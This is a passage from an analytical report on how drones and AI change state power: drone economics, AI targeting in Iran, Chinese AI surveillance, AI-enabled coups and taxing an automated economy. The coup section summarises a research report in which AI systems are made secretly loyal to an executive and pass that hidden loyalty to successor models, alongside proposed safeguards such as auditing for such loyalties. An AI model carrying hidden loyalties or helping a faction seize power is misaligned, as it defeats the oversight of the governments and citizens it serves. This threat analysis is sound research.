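| Patriot, assuming it never misses | $3,000,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Interceptor drone, 60% success | $6,700 | $10,000 |
| Interceptor drone, 4.2 missions per success | $16,800 | $25,200 |

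Even in the last row, the interceptors cost less than the Shahed. Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025.

A ratio like this leaves out the value of the drone's target. Suppose a Shahed has an even chance of destroying a $10 million transformer. Letting it through costs $5 million on average, so even a $3 million missile is worth firing. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* makes this point about the US Navy, which was criticized for using $2 million missiles against $2,000 drones in the Red Sea. Those missiles protected merchant ships over a wide area, while a cheap gun protects only the ship that carries it. In one engagement, a missile came within a mile of a $2 billion destroyer before the ship's gun stopped it.

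The ratio also excludes the radar that finds the target and the people who wait for it. *Four Years On* (2026), from the British defense institute RUSI, explains that each of Ukraine's mobile air defense teams covers only a small area. A given drone is very unlikely to pass close to any one team, so Ukraine needs deep belts of teams, which require a lot of people.

The price of a missile also doesn't reflect how scarce it is, so a rich country can afford missiles and still run out. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, the defenders fired more than 800 Patriots in three days, according to Livingstone's *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (2026). CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* notes that the US Army expected only 172 new ones that fiscal year.

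Attackers also pay for the drones that miss. A Shahed costs $35,000, but fewer than 10 percent hit their targets, so each hit costs Russia at least $350,000. Russia can keep this up because it makes more than 6,000 long-range attack drones a month. At the Shahed's price, a month's output would cost at least $210 million, far more than most rebel groups could raise.

### What armed groups have done with drones

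ACLED, an organization that records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that attacked with drones at least once between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 58 first did so in 2025, according to ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025). Because the count includes groups that attacked only once, it measures how far drones have spread, not how much they have achieved. Government forces took part in 74 percent of violent events in 2025, the highest share in ACLED's six years of global data. That share includes attacks on government forces and the war between Russia and Ukraine, so it doesn't show that governments were winning.

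A group can use drones to harass a state, killing some soldiers and police without driving the rest from their posts. It can deny the state territory by making an area too dangerous for officials to stay or travel there. Or it can govern in the state's place, collecting taxes and settling disputes.

Armed groups in Colombia mostly use drones for harassment. ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks there in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defense ministry counted 61 and 333, The Guardian reported. The attacks spread from 12 municipalities to 41, out of about 1,100. Most hit police, army patrols or rival groups. In Mexico, the Jalisco cartel has a dedicated drone unit that scouts and attacks rival gangs, according to Solace Global Risk's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025). Both states still run most of the places under attack, although police who have to watch for drones have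 less time for other work.

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the al-Qaida affiliate JNIM keeps governments from controlling territory. It overran provincial capitals in Burkina Faso in 2025, and in Mali it attacked fuel tankers supplying the capital. Drones had a supporting role. ACLED attributes JNIM's success in overrunning these towns to squads on motorcycles and in other vehicles that overwhelm army positions, and says the group increasingly uses drones in such assaults. ADF Magazine counts nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024, and attributes more than half to JNIM and a Malian separatist group. JNIM also taxes villages and enforces its own rules in parts of the countryside, but it did both before it had armed drones.

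The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, were also governing before they began attacking Red Sea shipping with drones and missiles in late 2023. They had taken the capital in 2014. The Red Sea route had carried about a tenth of the world's seaborne trade, and many companies diverted their ships around Africa. Drones helped a movement that few governments recognize deny rich states the use of a sea lane. But much of the Houthis' equipment came from Iran, so their success is weak evidence of what a group could do without a sponsor.

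Myanmar's rebels are closer to Orwell's common people. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) describes how, after the 2021 coup, they built and armed drones from commercial parts and shared designs and advice. In late 2023, an alliance of ethnic armies used drones in an offensive that took dozens of army posts. One member, the Arakan Army, then captured most of the western state of Rakhine, where it runs courts and collects taxes. It could take and govern this territory because it had a large ground force and a political organization as well as drones.

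Elsewhere in Myanmar, the rebels' drone advantage didn't last. The Lowy Institute reports that the junta adopted drones too, escalated its air campaign and advanced in Mandalay and Shan states in 2025. Conscription and Chinese pressure on the rebels also contributed to the junta's recovery.

Drone warfare can quickly become a contest between foreign suppliers, as it has in Sudan's civil war. Drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, according to ACLED figures cited in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army with drone technology. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming them.

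In these cases, drones have been most useful for driving the state's people out or keeping them away. The groups that govern had fighters, tax collectors and judges on the ground, much as the armed groups in eastern Congo did. Even so, shutting a weak government out of a district can deprive it of its revenue and its monopoly on coercion there, whether or not anyone replaces it.

### The advantages of scale

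An earlier generation of drones also led to predictions that, if drones made advanced warfare cheap, the link between wealth and power might weaken and a "new medievalism" might emerge, in which many states and other groups could fight large wars. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It found that drones had not favored attackers, made weak states equal to strong ones or ended close combat.

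Their explanation is that radar and guided missiles have made the air extremely dangerous since the 1960s. Success depends on finding the enemy while staying hidden, which takes jammers, decoys, sensors and trained people. Azerbaijan had all of these, plus Turkish help, when it beat Armenia in 2020. Even so, the battle that settled the war depended on about 400 soldiers who marched for five days through forests and ravines to the city of Shusha. Fog kept Azerbaijan's drones out of that battle. Armenia, the weaker side, used few drones and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort.

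Calcara and colleagues studied only large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms at takeoff. A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, and an FPV drone weighs only a few. Smaller drones are also easy to shoot down, but an army can afford to lose them. Plichta finds in *Precise mass in action* that Ukraine's long-range drones did severe harm to Russia between 2022 and early 2025 despite their vulnerability. RUSI explains that Ukraine launches hundreds at a time, and the handful that get through can set fire to an oil refinery. It adds that Russia has had to spread its air defenses across a huge country, which has left gaps near the front.

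Drones have clearly helped Ukraine against Russia, whose economy is about ten times the size. But Ukraine is itself a state, with a tax system, more than 160 makers of first-person-view (FPV) drones and billions of dollars in foreign aid. A rebel band that launches three drones a week can't wear down an air defense network.

The fighting in 2026 also shows how a defender with money can make a cheap weapon obsolete. Almost 19 percent of Russia's drones reached their targets in some months of autumn 2025. By March 2026 the share had fallen to 8 percent as interceptors arrived in large numbers, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Air Defenses*. Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). The first jet model flew at 300 to 350 kilometers an hour, about twice as fast as the old Geran, and later ones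 have reached 650.

Jet drones cost several times as much as the old ones, and the interceptors that can catch them are also harder to make cheaply. Ukraine was stopping 55 percent of jet drones by late September (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*) and stopped 84 percent in one raid a few days later. President Zelenskyy said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. Expensive missiles remain much harder to stop. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) finds that Ukraine often intercepts more than 85 percent of Shahed-type drones but stopped only about 10 percent of ballistic missiles in 2026.

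Jamming has followed a similar course. Ukrainian units build their own radio links to resist it, and both armies use drones that trail a fiber-optic cable and have no radio signal to jam. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) describes electronic warfare as critical to Ukraine's defense but less and less effective. Each change favors the side with engineers who can redesign a drone in weeks and factories that can then build thousands. The advantage rarely lasts, because both sides can buy most of the parts and quickly copy each other's designs. CNAS (2024) gave this copying as one reason drones had not been decisive for either army.

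Supply chains limit both states and rebels. Russia's first jet drone used a Chinese engine, and early in 2026 a Chinese state company supplied 46 tons of raw material for Russian drone bodies. Rebels in Myanmar also depend on commercial parts. A supplier country could cut off a small group more easily than a large state with money and smugglers, but motors and cameras that are also used in toys and farm equipment are very hard to control.

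The price of a usable weapon depends on the opponent. A $400 drone can drive soldiers out of a remote post in Burkina Faso that has no jammer. Even a $35,000 drone achieves little against Ukraine's interceptors unless hundreds of others fly with it. Cheap drones therefore threaten poor states with scattered garrisons much more than they threaten rich ones.

### AI targeting in Iran

Rich states can also use AI to get more out of the expensive weapons they already have. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that this depends on their institutions. He describes AI as a way to make predictions more easily, which makes good data and human judgment more valuable. For example, an AI forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Companies succeed with AI where they have plenty of reliable data and clear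 goals. Both are harder to get in war, because the enemy hides and deceives, conditions change, and people on the same side disagree about what they want.

Lindsay therefore expected AI to be most useful in logistics, administration and intelligence, and to make strong institutions stronger. He underestimated how quickly the technology would improve, and today's agents can do much more than the prediction tasks he had in mind. But better models don't remove the need for accurate information about the target or for someone to decide whether to strike it.

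The war in Iran tested both. Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff choose targets. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). We can't tell from this figure how many targets the same forces would have hit without Maven, or therefore how much AI contributed. But if people had found and checked every target by hand, that work could easily have limited the pace of the strikes.

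A rebel group with the same software would gain far less, because it has no satellites to supply the images and few weapons to aim at the targets the software finds. In this use, AI most helps the force that already has the most satellites and weapons to coordinate, which raises money sensitivity.

Speed also makes it harder to catch mistakes. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,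 said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A human decision offers more protection when the person has more time to make it. Reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours, at half an hour each, would take 21 people working without a break. At two minutes each, two people could do it, but they would have little chance of noticing that a building marked as military was now a school. Outdated intelligence is the kind of failure we would expect if Lindsay is right, whichever part of the process was at fault. A richer state can pay for more reviewers and newer images, but these help only if its commanders are willing to slow down and use them.

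## Does AI make it cheaper to watch and control a population?

A ruler needs much more detailed knowledge of people to govern them than to bomb them, and also needs agents willing to enforce the rules. Local lords once supplied both, and officials, police and soldiers later took over. All of them cost money, could hide information from the ruler and could refuse an order. AI might reduce all three problems. The best measurements so far concern surveillance, and nearly all of them come from China.

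### What agents cost

Rulers often had to choose between agents who knew a place and agents who had no ties to it. China's Qing dynasty barred magistrates from serving in their home provinces and moved them every few years so that they wouldn't side with local families. But a magistrate from elsewhere might not speak the local dialect, and he depended on clerks and tax runners who had lived in the county all their lives and had their own interests to protect. With good records, a central government could use software to learn about a place without relying as much on people who have loyalties there.

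Close surveillance took even more people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people, and roughly twice as many informants.

An invented example shows how much AI could save. Suppose 10 million people each write 2,000 words of messages a day. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can cover 60 people, so reading everything would take about 167,000 clerks. At $10,000 a year each, they would cost $1.7 billion a year. A model that costs 20 cents per million words could read the same messages for about $1.5 million a year, and it would still be much cheaper than the clerks at a hundred times that price. These figures leave out the cost of intercepting the messages and acting on them.

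AI could also take over decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, such as whom to stop or whose form to question. Some officials use that discretion to take bribes or spare their neighbors. Or a government could have AI check every recording from police officers' cameras instead of a small sample. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how China uses AI throughout its criminal justice system, from policing to "smart courts." But discretion can also protect a ruler, because a local official can quietly stop enforcing a rule that is about to start a riot.

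Disobedience by the state's own agents is the hardest problem to solve. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* counts cheaper surveillance and help with disloyal agents among AI's main advantages for autocrats. So far, AI has mostly replaced people who do surveillance, while police officers still make the arrests.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Chinese police have bought so much facial recognition software that researchers can test whether it works. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches 28,023 contracts between Chinese security agencies and AI firms with 9,267 episodes of unrest in news reports from 2014 to 2020. The episodes include protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. Police bought more AI in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture (a unit of local government that contains several counties).

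Police therefore tend to buy AI where they already have trouble, so a simple comparison of places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues use the weather instead. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out locally. The researchers ask whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimate

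unrest = b₁·W + b₂·A + b₃·(W × A) + (adjustments)

where W is how much the weather favors unrest and A is the police's existing stock of AI contracts, both measured in standard deviations from the average. They find that b₁ is about 0.92 and b₃ about −0.23. One standard deviation more AI thus reduces the effect of the weather by a quarter. When they measure AI and surveillance cameras together, the reduction is at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

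The study is better evidence that AI weakened one trigger of unrest than that it made prefectures calmer overall, so the result doesn't mean that AI reduced all unrest by a quarter. In the simplest version of the test, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, although it is stronger with controls for population. For AI and cameras together, b₂ is positive, which means that prefectures had more unrest in average weather as they acquired more equipment, probably because police buy equipment when they expect trouble.

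AI replaced some police work. In the year after buying it, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Within two years of a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, an AI supplier had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. As in Tilly's account of war and taxation, spending on control helped build the means for more control. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

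### Arrests in place of welfare

Better information may also change how a government keeps order. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to use welfare and public services to keep everyone content. Once he can identify the committed opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 100 committed opponents. Keeping everyone content with welfare costs $100 a person, or $1 million, and each arrest costs $2,000. If one suspect in 50 is a real opponent, the police have to make 5,000 arrests to catch them all, at a cost of $10 million. If one suspect in four is, they need only 400 arrests, which cost $800,000, less than the welfare.

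Xu tests the theory on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance system that reached some Chinese counties before others. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and identity scanners in hotels and stations. If someone on a watchlist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. Counties that had completed this phase by 2005 later spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on public security than other counties, depending on the method.

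The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Police there made about 0.1 more arrests of political activists per county each year than police in other counties. The average was 0.13, so political arrests almost doubled. The result holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression was heaviest, are left out. By 2017, however, the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that people had learned to hide.

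In the first-phase counties, security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere, while welfare spending grew by about 31 million less and farm spending by 10 million less. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, and these local budgets don't include that cost, so the shift in spending may not mean that keeping order became cheaper. The evidence on public services is also mixed. Second-phase pilot counties had fewer hospital beds than expected, but no fewer welfare centers or pupils in school.

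The first-phase comparison has another weakness. Xu identifies the counties that finished early from awards that the security ministry gave to about 40 prefectures, and the police in those prefectures may have been unusually zealous in other ways.

### Newer models and other countries

The data on police contracts end in 2019 and the data on political arrests in 2017, before China had capable language models. These studies may understate what governments can now do, because a system that can read messages and follow up on them is a different tool from a camera that matches faces. They may also overstate it if people have adapted to surveillance. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan 2025) finds that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of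 breaking the rules.

ASPI reports that Chinese agencies use language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. It also tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found that they censor pictures as well as text. Its research doesn't measure whether protest declined.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes users who asked ChatGPT to help design or promote tools for monitoring social media, one of them supposedly for a government client, but who generally did not ask it to do the monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) disclosed a larger Chinese operation to suppress dissent, which the company called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). If so, AI had not yet made this work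 cheap. However, OpenAI sees only what people ask its own models.

Outside China, there is more evidence of what governments watch than of what they gain from it. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites mapping that found surveillance cameras clustered where opposition parties organize, not where ordinary crime is highest. China has large police forces and its own AI industry, but a poorer government could buy the same cameras and lack the officers to respond to their alerts.

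### False alarms and frightened citizens

Even a large police force could struggle with the number of alerts from an AI surveillance system. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99 percent accurate, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police would have to ignore most alerts or spend their time alienating people who have done nothing.

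They argue that more computing power cannot change this arithmetic. That is true if the error rate is fixed, but a better model might have a lower one. The results below assume that the system catches all ten threats.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Real threats among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |

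In the last row, a small police team could investigate everyone on the list. AI agents could also recheck a longer list, but this helps only if they have information that the first round of checks lacked.

Bad data may be harder to overcome than the arithmetic. People who fear the police use coded language, leave their phones at home and pretend to be loyal. Officials hide incidents when their superiors in the capital want calm and exaggerate threats when they want vigilance. A stronger model may detect some of this deception, but it can't recover an opinion that someone has never expressed. Fear can therefore prevent open opposition while leaving the ruler badly informed about how much hidden opposition exists.

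In November 2022, people across China protested against pandemic lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, the movement had grown for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. The government soon lifted most restrictions but also detained some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that surveillance works best on people the police already suspect. A crowd of people with no record of dissent is much harder to predict.

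### Soldiers who refuse

When surveillance fails to prevent an uprising, a ruler needs people willing to use force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. This reluctance has brought down several governments. In February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on a crowd in Petrograd and mutinied the next morning. Other regiments joined them, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated within days. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

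Often, though, rulers find others who will obey. In 1989, the commander of China's 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him, and the army went in under other officers and killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited many of its police abroad, and with help from Saudi troops it put down a mostly Shia uprising in 2011. In January 2026, Iran's government faced the country's largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to the use of live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

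Refusal can therefore check a ruler, but not reliably. It works when it spreads faster than the ruler can find replacements. Famous cases may make this seem more common than it is, because historians pay less attention to one officer who refuses and achieves nothing. Historians may also miss the orders that rulers never gave because they feared soldiers would disobey. In Leipzig in October 1989, local officials held their forces back from a crowd of about 70,000.

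Soldiers have this leverage only while rulers need them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of the samurai, whose social position collapsed once peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. Japan's new army still needed the peasants, but Carvalho explores an extreme case, which he considers unlikely, where AI and robots mean that military power no longer depends on population at all.

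### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought, a research organization, argues that AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Its report covers three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president might insist that military robots obey him as commander in chief. Their developers might also train them to follow the law, without settling which comes first when his orders are illegal.
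- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company might order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then do the same to its successor, until an army bought one.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into the army's robots.

The plotters might not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. AI could also make a plot easier to hide by reducing the number of people involved. If each person has a 5 percent chance of giving the plot away, it is 99 percent likely to leak with 100 people, 40 percent with ten, and about 10 percent with two. It is likewise hard for a large firm to hide tax evasion from the government,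 because so many people are involved.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this would require much more capable AI. Models have since improved a lot, especially at hacking and writing software. But no army has replaced most of its soldiers with robots, and two of the three routes depend on wide use of AI in government or the military. A leader could replace officials sooner, for example by using AI to enforce minor laws only against opponents. The report gives no probability for a coup, and its scenarios illustrate what could happen.

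### What might stop it

Replacing many people with one system creates a new weakness. Forethought warns that robots designed by a single AI developer might share flaws that let a hacker seize many at once. A hacker could not take over human soldiers this way. The risk threatens the ruler as well as everyone else. He could reduce it by buying from several suppliers or keeping human officers in charge of some units, but then he would again depend on people who might refuse orders.

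Developers can also train AI to refuse. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But a user who is refused can try another model or remove the safeguards from an open-weight one. A model's refusal therefore protects people only if the ruler has no good substitute, whereas a soldier's refusal can lead others in the army to refuse too.

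AI could also help citizens search leaked contracts, document police abuse or organize without central leaders whom the police can arrest. There is little evidence yet on how much this helps. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to have the advantage at first, because advanced surveillance is expensive and needs central coordination. They expect citizens to learn how to evade it over time. Protesters in Hong Kong evaded cameras with masks, umbrellas and laser pointers.

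Laws can restrict surveillance where courts can enforce them. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, a lone protester whom police had identified with the help of Moscow's subway cameras. The ruling set a precedent for the court's member states, but Russia had already stopped recognizing the court.

Democracies also have gaps in their rules. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including license plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found weak rules and ineffective human oversight in democracies as well as autocracies, though they had expected large differences between types of government. They chose systems used for surveillance, policing or information control, so their study can't show how common these failures are across government.

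Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and preventing any single person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. A leader who already has such a force could ignore these rules, so they need to be in place before anyone has one.

### A stronger state or a stronger faction

AI could strengthen one group within a government without strengthening the state as a whole. That group could use the state's powers without the consent of the rest of the government, even if the state became no more reliable at enforcing its laws and collecting its taxes, regardless of who was in office.

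China's pandemic health codes determined who could travel, and a red code meant quarantine. In 2022, officials in Henan province turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from traveling to a protest in Zhengzhou about their frozen savings. A system built to control disease had given a few local officials a new power over their opponents. Zhengzhou's city government later punished five officials.

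Rulers have often weakened their states to protect themselves. In the 1980s, Saddam Hussein promoted Iraqi officers for their loyalty and closely restricted what commanders could do, partly to prevent a coup. His army fought poorly against Iran for years and improved after he gave capable officers more freedom. With AI that was loyal to him, a ruler might be able to have an effective army without fearing its commanders. If the AI was secretly loyal to someone else, the army would be just as effective, but that person could turn it against the ruler.

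Arrests, tax receipts and battlefield results could improve in the same way whether AI was strengthening the state or a faction inside it. It would be more useful to know who can give the AI systems orders and whether anyone else can stop those orders.

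## Can states still tax, and will they still need taxpayers, when machines do the work?

Even a ruler who had replaced every soldier and official with machines would need money to run the machines. Rich countries now raise much of their money from people's pay. Social security contributions and personal income tax, in nearly equal parts, supply about half of the average OECD member's tax revenue. Consumption taxes supply another 31 percent and corporate income tax 12 percent, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025).

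Personal income tax also falls on pensions, dividends and the earnings of the self-employed. The OECD (2025) separated these sources for the first time, using figures from 29 countries. Wages were the largest source in all 29 and supplied more than 60 percent of the tax in 24. Income from capital supplied less than 5 percent in ten countries. If wages account for about 70 percent of income tax and nearly all social security contributions, taxes on pay make up roughly two-fifths of the average OECD member's revenue. Consumption taxes depend on wages too, because most people spend most of what they earn.

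### Labor's falling share

In the United States, workers' share of income is shrinking. Between 2021 and 2025, employees' pay and benefits fell from 53.0 to 50.9 percent of all the income that production generates in the country, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. In the third quarter of 2026, they were 49.6 percent (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). The only full year below half so far is 1929, at 49.5 percent, but many more Americans worked for themselves then, and the measure leaves out their earnings.

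AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in labor's share, because the decline began too long ago. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that a separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the reasons. The latest drop, 1.3 points since 2025, came during a boom in AI investment, but the share fell by just as much between 2021 and 2022.

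To see how a larger shift would affect revenue, suppose a country has 100 units of income, 60 from wages and 40 from capital, and its government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent.

| | Tax on wages | Tax on capital income | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages 60, capital 40 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Wages 40, capital 60 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Wages 40, capital 60, capital rate raised to 20% | 12 | 12 | 24 |

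If wages fall by a third, the government loses an eighth of its revenue, which a moderate rise in the tax rate on capital would make up. Growth could also make up the loss, since the old rates would again raise 24 units if AI made the economy a seventh larger. But wages would be about 46 units instead of 60, so more people would need the government's help.

Taxing the remaining wages more heavily works less and less well. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches one. If s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when taxes rise, the ceiling is

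maximum wage-tax revenue / output = s / (1 + ε·s)

With ε at 0.5, the most a wage tax can raise is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, 33 percent when it is 40 percent, and under 10 percent when it is 10 percent. At a labor share of 10 percent, no wage tax could pay for a modern European state.

### Spending, profits, chips and tokens

Governments have rebuilt their tax systems before in response to changes in the economy, though sometimes late. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points to the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and value-added tax in the second half of the century. Value-added tax is a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production.

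Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. A shareholder who never earns a wage still pays a consumption tax whenever she spends. They prove that a constant tax on spending at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages plus a one-time levy at that rate on existing wealth. For example, a 25 percent sales tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth, because either way a given sum buys a fifth less. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. If the government pays everyone an equal sum from the proceeds, the poor receive more than they pay in tax.

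The weakness of a consumption tax is that owners who reinvest their profits in more data centers pay nothing until they or their heirs spend the money. This problem would be greatest in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use much of it for purposes other than human consumption. Taxing human spending would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent. Capital that grew by 10 percent a year before the tax would still grow by about 6 percent after it.

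Before that stage, they advise against taxing chips and robots, because that discourages investment in the machines that produce the income. They make an exception for rents, which are profits above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. If a company earns $10 billion a year from a model it would have built to earn $3 billion a year, a tax on the other $7 billion doesn't stop it from building the model. The $7 billion is hard to identify, though, because a large profit may be the reward for a risky project that could easily have failed. Investors who expect governments to tax every success heavily will take fewer risks.

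States could also tax a new unit, the token. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and developers usually bill by them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, set as a percentage of the bill.

Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes only on final use, such as a household's chatbot subscription, and Irwin and colleagues agree. That keeps the tax from distorting how businesses produce things, but it exempts companies that use AI to replace workers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, therefore consider a tax on companies' use of AI. An American employer owes payroll tax on a clerk's wages but none on the software that replaces the clerk, so the tax system favors the software even when both cost the same before tax. A tax on business use would reduce that bias, but it would also fall on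 AI that helps employees do their jobs better.

Counting tokens is hard. The same sentence can have a different token count in another model or language. A company could underreport the count, hide the tokens a model uses for reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the numbers. If that failed, tax offices would assume an average amount of use for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The first two methods don't yet work reliably. A percentage tax on the bill largely avoids the problem, because the tax office can check invoices instead of tokens.

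A fixed charge per token would also become outdated quickly. A charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10 percent tax when a million tokens cost $10, and a 100 percent tax once the price falls to $1.

### Which tax bases can leave?

A data center is hard to hide from a tax collector because it is huge, stays in one place and draws enough metered power for a city. Virginia's lawmakers recently approved a tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first in America. But the tax base is much more mobile before construction, because a tax can persuade a company to build its next data center elsewhere. A government that raises the rate once a data center is finished may collect well for a few years and then attract no new ones.

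Profits are far easier to move. An AI company can transfer ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other branches pay that subsidiary to use it. The model can also run on computers in another country, and customers may not notice.

| What the government taxes | What it has to know | How taxpayers can avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Which country the company earned them in | Assign software and patents to a subsidiary abroad |
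| Consumption | Sales to final buyers | Save the money or spend it abroad |
| Chips or computing time | How much hardware a company owns or rents | Build or rent in another country |
| Electricity | Meter readings | Build elsewhere or use more efficient chips |
| Tokens | Sales of AI services | Run an open-weight model in-house |

The last row could become a serious gap. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would work better for large clusters than for a few machines in an office.

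Corporate taxes have so far continued to raise substantial revenue, and not only in rich countries, even though companies can shift profits across borders. Across the 131 jurisdictions with OECD data, corporate tax rose from 12.4 percent of revenue in 2000 to 17.8 percent in 2022, according to Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century*. RegFollower reports that large multinationals paid almost half of the corporate tax total.

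Profits vary more than wages. In 2024 Norway's corporate tax revenue fell by 2.2 percent of national output and Korea's by 1.1 percent, according to the OECD. A state that replaced wage taxes with taxes on a few AI companies would have to save in good years or borrow in bad ones.

### Who collects when the companies are abroad?

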